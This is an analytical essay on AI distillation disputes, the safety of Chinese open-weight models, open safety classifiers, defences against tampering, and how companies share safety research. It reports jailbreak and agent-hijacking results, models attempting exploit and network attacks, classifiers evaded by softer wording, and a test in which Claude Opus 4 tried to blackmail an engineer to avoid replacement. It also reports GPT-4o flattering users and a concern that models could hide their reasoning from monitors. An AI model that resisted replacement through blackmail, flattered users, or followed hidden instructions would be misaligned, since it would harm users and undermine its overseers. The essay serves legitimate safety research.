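The FBI and two other American security agencies made similar accusations on 8 September 2026, in an advisory that named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The next day, China's foreign ministry told the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). None of the four companies immediately responded to the reporter's request for comment. Alibaba also did not immediately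 comment on the 151 million exchanges, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026).

Chinese officials had taken a different line in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. The Straits Times published the Reuters investigation as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

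The same investigation reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found researchers describing the practice openly. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. So some Chinese developers trained on the outputs of American models, which fits the officials' defence better than the ministry's talk of self-reliance. The papers don't confirm Anthropic's claims about fraudulent accounts or its counts of exchanges.

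### What it would mean for safeguards not to transfer

In February, Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" safeguards. By September, it was stating without qualification that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer".

A model distilled from Claude necessarily lacks Anthropic's system-level safeguards, because they run on Anthropic's servers. A model built without Claude would lack them too, so their absence doesn't make distillation worse than other ways of building a model.

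Refusals trained into a model are a better test of Anthropic's claim. If distillation doesn't copy them, the accused companies' models should help with harmful requests much more often than Claude does. That result would fit the claim without proving it, because the developers might simply have done too little safety training. Firm refusals would count against the claim, at least as worded in September.

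### DeepSeek in 2025

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published tests of three DeepSeek models. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three, responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models, according to NIST (2025).

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, which it defines as hiding malicious instructions in an email, website or file that an AI agent will read while working for its user. GovConExec reported that DeepSeek's agents were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow such instructions, and that they often sent phishing emails or gave away passwords in the simulation.

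Missing filters probably don't explain the whole gap. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* lists the American models as GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 and gpt-oss, and puts American models' compliance with jailbroken requests at 5 to 12 percent. Like DeepSeek's models, gpt-oss is open-weight. If its compliance rate is in that range, a model can resist common jailbreaks without a filter around it.

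These DeepSeek models came out before the campaigns that Anthropic has dated, so the results can't show the effect of training on Claude. The models could still have learned from other American models, since OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its reasoning traces around the release of R1.

### The mixed result for GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so any filter on Z.ai's service did not affect the results.

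To test refusals, CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, covering attack planning, building malicious code, sabotage and evading defences. It tried them first without a jailbreak, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests in both tests. The jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed, which CAISI measured by looking for keywords a useful answer would contain.

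GLM-5.2 behaved quite differently when it worked as an agent. It never refused during the ten tasks CAISI gave it from ExploitBench, a public test of the ability to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in software. In each task, the model receives a flawed version of the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and has up to 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can.

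These results are compatible. The user announces a crime in the first test, but in the second sets a technical problem that a security researcher might also set. A model that has learned to react to stated bad intentions would refuse the first request but help with the second, so an attacker could get its help by leaving out the motive. It isn't obvious that a model should refuse all such work, since defenders need exploits to test their systems. A company running a closed model can block the work by default and make exceptions for customers it has vetted, but a developer can't check who is using a model that people have downloaded.

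GLM-5.2 was less cautious about biology. It answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.

GLM-5.2's best results were on resisting hijacking. CAISI had the model work in a simulated office and hid instructions in the office's invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI first tried 31 public attacks on a separate set of scenarios, then used the most effective ones in the real test. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept writing new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models. This second test is weaker evidence because it used only one malicious task and one hiding place.

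If GLM-5.2 was in fact distilled from Claude, its refusals are evidence against the September version of Anthropic's claim. They are built into the model's weights and withstand public jailbreaks, at least until someone retrains the model to remove them. The exploit results are closer to what Anthropic warned about. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and nothing in the model stopped it from using them.

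Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay shows that the company saw a risk, but not how well the controls worked. The House Committee on Homeland Security, which is strongly critical of Chinese models, later wrote that NIST had identified Z.ai's newest model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

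### Kimi K3 and the joint test

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which mostly measured what the model could do. K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

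The testers also had K3 try a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Breaking into a company's network is more plainly an attack than writing an exploit for a known flaw, so K3's compliance is perhaps more worrying than GLM-5.2's. But the testers ran only a selection of hacking tests, and K3 might refuse a user who says they plan to commit a crime, as GLM-5.2 usually did.

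The table keeps the kinds of safety apart. A dash means that the published summaries give no headline result.

| Measure | DeepSeek R1-0528 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing openly malicious hacking requests | – | Refused most of 30 | – |
| Refusing to build exploits as an agent | – | Refused none of 10 | Safeguards did not prevent attempts |
| Refusing sensitive biology questions | – | Refused more than other Chinese models, fewer than American ones | – |
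| Resisting jailbreaks | Answered 94%, against 8% for American models | Still refused most hacking requests | – |
| Resisting agent hijacking | 12 times likelier to fail than American models | No failures against public attacks | – |

The DeepSeek and GLM columns don't show a trend, because they describe different companies' models and CAISI used different tests.

### Why the results can't be pinned on distillation

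The testers don't know what the companies trained on, and the dates of the alleged copying often don't fit the models' release dates. Anthropic's figures for Zhipu (Z.ai) cover June and July, but the company released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, so much of that material came too late to train it. The dates fit Kimi K3 better, because Moonshot allegedly began collecting material well before the model's release. Anthropic draws its clearest link between Alibaba's campaign and Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but the tests above focused on other companies' models.

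There is also no version of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 that was trained the same way but without any outputs from American models, so nobody can separate the effect of distillation from everything else the developer did. This matters because, in Budathoki and colleagues' controlled experiments, fine-tuning on harmless tasks weakened some student models' refusals about as much without a teacher model as with one.

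The comparison with American models also can't show whether GLM-5.2's training left it with weaker refusals than Claude's. In its safety tests, CAISI ran Claude and GPT-5.5 with their classifiers on, as the public would use them, and GLM-5.2 with no outside filter. This is a fair way to find out what each product will help with, but some of the American refusals may have come from a classifier. CAISI switched these classifiers off for its capability tests, so a fairer comparison of the models' refusals without them is possible.

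Even two tests of the same model can be hard to compare. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's service, with a filter and reasoning switched on, to K3 on another company's servers, with neither. Any difference in the results could come from the filter, the reasoning or the hosting.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, doubts that distillation explains much of these companies' progress. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he argued that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He took Moonshot and MiniMax more seriously, since at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange their traffic would total 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's set of example answers. But adding a teacher's answers sometimes makes a student worse. The best models also now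 depend on reinforcement learning, which requires a model to learn from its own attempts, and a rival's answers can't replace those.

Lambert was responding to the February figures. In two weeks of July, DeepSeek's traffic was about 80 times the amount he had called negligible. His point about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on volume, but Claude can help with that training too, by writing tasks and grading the student model's attempts. According to The Straits Times, two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. An American official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed.

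Lambert's doubts are about capability, but a dataset too small to make a model much more capable could still weaken its refusals, as the harmless dataset did in Budathoki and colleagues' experiments. A developer could then repair the damage with its own safety training or leave it unrepaired.

A controlled comparison could separate these possibilities. A developer would make two copies of one base model, then train the first on Claude's answers to a set of prompts and the second on answers to the same prompts from another source, such as human writers. The effect of using Claude as the teacher would be the share of harmful requests the first copy helps with minus the share the second helps with. The developer would then give both copies identical safety training and measure the difference again, repeating the experiment several times to rule out chance. Both copies would have to be tested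 with the same outside filters, or with none.

A large difference that disappeared after safety training would suggest that the follower's later choices matter more than the source of its data. The accused companies are best placed to run this experiment on their own models, but they have little reason to publish the result. Anthropic says it has studied distilled models and found that they can help people gain dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, even when the training data contained little about either subject. It could publish how often those models refused to help, alongside the results for a copy trained without Claude's outputs.

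## What open weights add

CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, with no filter, because Z.ai had released the weights. A follower that downloads a model can do the same. Unlike a closed model's customers, it can also read the model's internal activations, train the model further, and repeat a test many times without the risk that someone will change the model or close its account. It starts with whatever refusals the original developer trained into the weights.

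Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, used this freedom to test whether safety classifiers catch the harmful requests that a model would actually answer, since blocking a request the model would refuse anyway adds little. Karne took 647 harmful requests, each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt wording, and sampled eight answers to each version from Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B. Gemma complied at least once with 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer wording. Karne then set four text classifiers so that each flagged 1 percent of ordinary prompts. The best classifier missed 153 of those 344 requests, and the worst missed 321.

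A patient person could run that part of the study through an API, but to find the cause, Karne had to look inside one of the classifiers, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Its internal signal for harm weakened as the wording softened, even though the intent was the same. Karne computed the average difference in activations between blunt and indirect requests and added it to the activations for the indirect ones. Among requests Gemma would answer, the share that Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 26 to 100 percent. Retraining the classifier on all three wordings raised its catch rate on such requests from 24 to 98 percent, but it also flagged more harmless text. A version trained with added harmless examples in all three wordings caught 89 percent.

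Weights don't come with the training data or code that produced them. A developer trying to copy a technique can find where in the network a refusal arises and still not know which examples trained the model to refuse. This is one reason *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls for openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights. A download also leaves out the filters used alongside the model, unless the original developer releases those separately.

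### Classifiers that anyone can download

Several developers have released such filters. Meta released an early one, Llama Guard, in 2023, and *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) credits it with establishing the usual design. Meta fine-tuned a language model to read a prompt, and optionally an answer, alongside a list of hazards. Because the list is part of the input, a developer can replace it without retraining the classifier.

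| Classifier | Takes in | Returns | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | A list of hazards, a prompt and optionally an answer; version 4 also takes images | Safe or unsafe, with the hazards involved | Meta's Llama licence |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | A safety policy and a prompt or answer | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" to whether the text breaks the policy | Google's Gemma terms |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Any written policy and the text to judge | A verdict and the reasoning behind it | Apache 2.0 |
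| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | A prompt or answer, judged against built-in categories | Safe, controversial or unsafe, the category, and whether an answer was a refusal | Apache 2.0 |

Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, alter and sell the software, while Meta and Google restrict how theirs can be used. Qwen3Guard also has a streaming version that checks an answer token by token, as Anthropic's output classifier does.

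OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes gpt-oss-safeguard as an open version of Safety Reasoner, a tool the company built for its own products. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner to reason from a policy to a verdict by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16 percent of total computing power. The released version is less accurate than the original. On an internal test that required a model to apply several policies to the same text and get every label right, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3 percent and Safety Reasoner 52.2 percent. OpenAI also warns that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than either open model.

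In an independent comparison, *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 classifiers on English and Chinese prompts, many of them disguised by common attack methods. It also tested the classifiers on the reasoning and answers that four models produced in response. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Classifier | Prompts | Reasoning traces | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
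| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 57.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |

A developer that upgraded from Llama Guard 3 to Llama Guard 4 would have done worse on all three. The results may slightly favour Qwen3Guard, because Wu and colleagues took their labels from a majority vote of three Chinese models, one of them from Alibaba's Qwen family.

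Scores also vary widely by subject. The smallest versions of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma both scored below 50 on the TRACE prompts, but *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that both blocked more than 98 percent of harmful medical questions. Llama Guard wrongly blocked 6.4 percent of harmless clinical questions, and ShieldGemma 1.3 percent. A hospital could reasonably choose a classifier that scores poorly on a general test.

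Developers' own figures need particular care. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, reports an average F1 score of 90.0 for its largest Qwen3Guard classifier on seven sets of English prompts, ahead of every rival in its comparison. The classifier can be set to treat controversial material as either safe or unsafe, and Qwen used whichever setting scored better on each set. With either setting fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival, PolyGuard. A company running the classifier would have to pick one setting for each product without knowing in advance which would score better.

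### Who uses them

NVIDIA built its Aegis classifier by fine-tuning Llama Guard on its own safety data, according to *Opir* (2026). *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* uses Llama Guard 3 as the teacher for much smaller classifiers that can run without a graphics chip. Llama Guard also filtered training data in two experiments described earlier, ThinkSafe and the reproduction of deliberative alignment by Pathmanathan and Huang. These uses are stronger evidence of spread than a download count because they show other developers building on the classifier.

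Other evidence shows only that the tools are easy to obtain. OVHcloud's *Safety first* explains that the French hosting company offers Qwen3Guard to its customers, and Microsoft's catalogue for business customers includes the smaller of OpenAI's safeguard models, under the entry *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*. Discord and the safety company SafetyKit tested gpt-oss-safeguard before its release, but OpenAI doesn't say whether either later used it in a product. Nobody can count how many chatbots use these classifiers, because companies can download them without telling anybody.

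In August 2026 the French developer Mistral released Shieldstral, a classifier for text and images with 3 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 license. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, the operator writes a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and the model returns a score based on the probability of each answer. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* reports Mistral's own figures, in which Shieldstral has an average F1 score of 84.9 on text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, which is nearly seven times larger, had the same score but did better on policies unlike those in Shieldstral's training data.

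Shieldstral looks like a combination of two predecessors, ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard. ShieldGemma also compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no", as *DARWIN* (2026) records, and gpt-oss-safeguard also lets operators write their own policies. Mistral may have copied both ideas, but each is a fairly obvious use of a language model, so the similarity is weak evidence of copying.

In November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material and published details of how it had tested the classifier. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcomed the test results in particular. Platforms had relied on a few classifiers whose makers published almost nothing about how well they worked. A platform that knows a classifier's error rates can use it more effectively, and other developers have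 results to improve on.

### From gpt-oss to gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI made the two gpt-oss-safeguard models by training its open-weight gpt-oss chat models to classify text. The company advises against using them as chatbots, but anyone with the weights can, so it tested how they behave in that role. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the results, which show how much of a model's safety training survives when its developer retrains it for another task.

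The table gives the percentage of answers that an automated grader did not judge unsafe. The first row is an unweighted average of the eleven categories in OpenAI's harder set of conversations, and the next three rows are individual categories from that set.

| Test | gpt-oss 120b | Safeguard 120b | gpt-oss 20b | Safeguard 20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eleven categories | 88.2 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
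| Users who state an intent to harm themselves | 95.0 | 86.4 | 89.3 | 83.5 |
| Violent crime | 81.7 | 79.2 | 74.4 | 65.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 96.7 | 94.5 | 86.6 | 96.7 |
| Non-violent crime, with a jailbreak | 97.9 | 98.2 | 96.0 | 91.6 |

OpenAI had not been trying to weaken the models' refusals, and most of them remained. It describes the losses as minor and limited to certain categories, but both models got worse in nine of the eleven. For the larger model, the share of unsafe answers to users who had stated an intent to harm themselves rose from 5 percent to nearly 14 percent.

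This is probably close to the best case for a derivative. OpenAI had made the original model, knew how it had trained the refusals, and tested for damage afterwards. It doesn't say whether the new training included any refusal examples, so some of the safety may come from that training rather than from the original model. Other derivatives have lost much more of their safety, including a small Gemma model that Budathoki and colleagues trained on harmless instructions.

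Removing the refusals from an open-weight model takes few resources. Casper and colleagues report that people have shared thousands of open-weight text models altered to disable their safeguards. A developer that builds on one of these copies may inherit the alteration, so it needs to know the model's history as well as its name.

### Safeguards that stay behind

Anthropic can put a classifier in front of Claude because every request passes through servers it controls. Anyone running a downloaded model controls the server and can leave the classifier out. The developer can't ban these users' accounts, because they don't have any. It also can't monitor their conversations, so it won't see a user returning to the same dangerous subject for weeks.

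When a developer corrects an open-weight model, the copies people have already downloaded don't change. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version for every user. If the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues checked, had had the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected model, but the faulty copies would have kept working.

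These safeguards can still help prevent misuse when a company hosts an open model for customers. Moonshot, for example, runs a filter on its own Kimi K3 service, and any host could do the same with Qwen3Guard or Shieldstral. But a person with enough hardware to run K3 privately can avoid the filter, and so can anyone who finds a less careful host.

### Safeguards built into the weights

A developer that wants safeguards to keep working after a model is downloaded has to build them into the model itself. The most promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data. Users can extract little about pathogens from a model that was never trained on text about them, whereas a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge in its weights.

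*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training models from scratch on filtered data. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge. They were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Casper and colleagues add that the filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

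Filtering has other limits. A filtered model could still answer dangerous questions when someone gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer, which matters now that models search the web. Other researchers found that a version of filtering didn't work on gpt-oss. In the studies so far, filtering seems to work for large fields of science but to work poorly for general tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to help with crimes. It may be hardest to apply to hacking, because attacking a system takes largely the same knowledge as defending it.

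Researchers also disagree about how much resistance is enough. Casper and colleagues say ten thousand training steps might take an attacker minutes and cost tens of dollars. *Deep Ignorance* argues that computing is cheap compared with collecting good enough training data, which could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. If so, filtering would stop a curious amateur but not a well-funded group, and its value depends on which of them the developer is worried about.

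Tamper-resistant training aims for a similar result in a model that has already learned the dangerous material. In one version, the developer simulates an attacker's retraining and adjusts the weights so that the retraining fails. Inventors often report that these methods withstand thousands of examples of hostile training, but Casper and colleagues found that the best withstand only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that fewer than 100 examples could reverse some methods for making a model "unlearn" a subject.

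Results from 2026 are no better. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested two defences, TAR and SEAM, that had kept attackers' success rate below 10 percent. Attacks that involved no retraining raised that rate to between 16 and 97 percent, because the harmful knowledge was still in the models. The paper proposes a stronger defence that lowers the rate, but not to its level without an attack.

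Leading open developers show little sign of having adopted any of this apart from filtering. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight models of 2025.

| Safeguard | Reports that mention it, of ten |
|---|---|
| Removing unsafe training data | 6 |
| Testing the model after deliberate tampering | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Tamper-resistant training | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 |
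| Ways to trace altered copies | 0 |

A developer may use a method without writing about it, so these counts are a lower limit on actual use. They are a better measure of what others can learn. Alibaba and Google each wrote one to three sentences about unsafe data, enough for a follower to know that they removed something but not to repeat the filtering. DeepSeek and Z.ai didn't mention the subject in the reports Casper and colleagues examined. A follower that fine-tunes one of these models inherits the effects of any filtering, but one that trains its own model has to work out for itself what to remove.

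### What closed developers learn from open models

Companies that keep their weights private also use safety work done on open models. In 2023, academic researchers built a test called ToxicChat from messages people had sent to Vicuna, an open chatbot. OpenAI used it in 2025 to measure Safety Reasoner, a model it has never released. Safety Reasoner scored 81.3 percent, slightly ahead of GPT-5 at 81.0 and the two open gpt-oss-safeguard models at 79.3 and 79.9.

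Researchers could share these messages because they ran the chatbot themselves. Customers' conversations with ChatGPT belong to a private log, and OpenAI has reasons of privacy and competition not to publish it. (The exchange went both ways, since Vicuna's makers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online.)

In the same report, OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks with attacks from another outside project, StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues published in 2024. It reused the attacks, which were hard to assemble, but inserted them into its own harmful requests and scored the answers with its own graders, since the requests and grading depended on its policies.

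Both are tests rather than defences, and OpenAI doesn't say that either led it to change a product. Open models may have contributed more to activation probes, which Anthropic and Google now use to screen traffic, since outside researchers can study activations only in models whose weights they hold. That contribution is harder to establish, because Google's engineers credited Anthropic, whose staff could study Claude's activations without any open model.

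### Whether openness spreads safety

Supporters of open weights argue that safety improves when more people can examine a model. Karne's study is a good example, because one researcher found a fault shared by classifiers from several companies, traced its cause and published a partial repair. The release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier without asking its developer for permission.

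Open models that don't refuse unsafe requests can even be useful for safety work. Other companies' models had refused to do some of Astroware's translations, whereas Qwen used an open model without safety training to write the unsafe answers for Qwen3Guard. Wu and colleagues used copies of open models with their refusals suppressed to make sure TRACE had enough dangerous text to test classifiers on.

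Opponents reply that releasing a model's weights gives its capabilities to everyone, including people who will remove the safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The same paper cites estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, so a dangerous capability that a leading developer restricts with classifiers and account checks could be available without those safeguards within a year.

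Much of the disagreement over open weights comes from treating all releases alike. A safety classifier with a few billion parameters adds almost nothing to what a criminal can do. Releasing it does let attackers practise against it in private, which is a real risk for any company that relies on that classifier alone. But without it, a small developer with no safety team may have no filter at all. The evidence so far suggests that releasing tools like these spreads safety techniques with little added risk.

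The case is weaker for the most capable general models. Anyone can use a model's capabilities on the day of its release, but the safety benefit comes only after someone has studied the model, published the results and persuaded other developers to act on them. Some of that research could use smaller or older models, or the kind of supervised access auditors have proposed, but not all of it, because a small model may lack the abilities that make a large one dangerous. Casper and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how much harm open models add beyond what closed ones already make possible, and that keeping the strongest models closed could concentrate a great deal of power in a few companies.

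Open-weight releases currently teach other developers less about safety than supporters of openness suggest. Developers publish the weights, which contain the model's capabilities, but say very little about how they filtered the training data or whether the model's protections survive tampering. OpenAI did more with gpt-oss. Before releasing the weights, it trained copies of the model for harmful purposes to see how dangerous they could become, and it published the results in a paper. Other developers could copy this test without adopting anything else from OpenAI, but when Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test.

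## Why leaders withhold or share techniques, and why followers adopt or skip them

Other leading open-weight developers could have copied OpenAI's published test of gpt-oss, but apparently none did. Followers might be willing to copy some other techniques, but the leader has told them too little to do so.

### Why a company might sit on safety research

Critics who accuse companies of safety hoarding usually attribute it to commercial motives. A company that sells to banks and hospitals can advertise a safer product as long as its rivals lack the technique. It may also expect a future law to require a level of protection that only it can provide, which would keep rivals out of the market until they caught up. But waiting for such a law is risky because someone else may publish the technique first and take the credit.

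Bad publicity is a more immediate worry. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, in an invented scenario, often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. Many of the headlines that followed were about Claude resorting to blackmail. Anthropic later found similar behaviour in other developers' models, but by then people associated it with Anthropic, which had published first. A rival's press office could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings.

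*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives an economic reason why companies may do too little of this research. Exploratory safety work has large upfront costs, and rivals can use the results without paying. Suppose a company spends $10 million developing a filter and publishes the method, and the filter is worth $4 million to it and to each of four rivals. The filter is worth $20 million to the industry, but the company that developed it loses $6 million. Keeping the method secret wouldn't raise the filter's direct value to the company, but it might attract enough extra customers to make the project worthwhile, and it would leave the rivals' users unprotected.

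Much safety work goes unpublished because writing a paper takes weeks that researchers could spend on the next experiment, and many internal results are small or negative. Developers may also withhold a new jailbreak because publishing it would help attackers. The hardest cases are methods that also improve capabilities. RLHF began largely as safety research, but it also helped make ChatGPT a product that people wanted to use. Methods for supervising a model on tasks that people can't easily check can also help a developer train a more capable model. An outsider who learns that a company has withheld such a method usually can't tell why.

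### What is known about publication rules

Most of the evidence is anecdotal because it comes from unnamed employees. The most specific reports concern Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on certain papers and that researchers needed several approvals to publish, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

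Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to the researchers, DeepMind held back work in which Google's own models did badly and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Competitive advantage would explain withholding its own poor results, but it less easily explains withholding a rival's. DeepMind may have done that to avoid helping attackers or starting a dispute with OpenAI.

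A six-month delay is also short compared with the 12 to 28 months that outsiders took to reproduce or use the techniques described earlier. DeepMind published its detailed paper on probes in January 2026, after the stricter rules came in, so those rules don't stop all useful safety work from being published. But if they did stop other papers, the public record would not show it.

Google has been late with more routine documents too. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had apparently promised to the American government and at international summits (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

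Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished, though this is one person's first-hand impression. Complaints about its economic research are better documented. Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, summarises a Wired report that OpenAI had become guarded about research showing that AI could harm the economy, and that at least two employees had quit in frustration. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, then told staff that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish on hard subjects. His memo wasn't about safety techniques, but the same preference would hold back a lot of safety research, because researchers often find a fault long before anyone can fix it.

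There is even less evidence about Anthropic. Two of its researchers have said anonymously that staff are generally free to publish safety work, and that teams weigh how useful a result is against the effort of writing it up. Anthropic's papers on Constitutional AI and on two generations of classifiers are consistent with this, but they can't show what the company withheld.

By autumn 2026, the argument over sharing had moved from papers to conversations with outsiders. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. All three deny sharing confidential information. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on sensitive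 information and that the firings were "not about raising safety concerns" (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties.

The dispute also shows how protecting a commercial secret can mean withholding information about a safety technique. Developers can check a model for problems by reading its reasoning traces. Balesni and Korbak feared that new designs would let models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and Balesni proposed that companies agree not to build designs that would hide this thinking. But whether this monitoring still works on a new model depends on the model's architecture, which is one of the things OpenAI guards most closely. A company can't easily warn its rivals that the method has stopped working without hinting at how its new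 model is designed.

Anthropic sets a similar limit. It agreed this autumn to give staff from METR "employee-like access" to its systems, but The Wall Street Journal reports that the deal excludes model architectures. METR also said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from a pilot there.

### Sharing between rivals

Companies can also share safety information with one another without publishing it. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to do so. The agreement covers vulnerabilities in models, threats such as attempts at unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum has not published the full text, so outsiders don't know how much a member must disclose or what happens if it doesn't. As described, the agreement mostly covers warnings, so a member might learn that a new jailbreak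 works on several companies' models and still have to develop its own defence.

In a more ambitious effort that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models through the API, with some external filters relaxed. Both published their findings in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 generally behaved as well as Claude or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more readily helped simulated users with drugs, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. OpenAI found that Claude was good at following a developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3. On a test of factual accuracy, Claude declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered far more and got more of them wrong.

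Each company learned about faults that its own staff might have missed and saw how the other tests its models, but neither had to explain how it trained its own. Even a fairly bitter commercial dispute need not stop this kind of exchange. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude the same summer over alleged breaches of its terms, but said it would still allow access for safety testing.

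Staff who change employers can bring more knowledge than a test report contains. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems more capable than people, then left for Anthropic in May 2024 and continued to work on much the same problems. California, where both companies are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids researchers from taking code or revealing confidential methods, but they remember which experiments failed.

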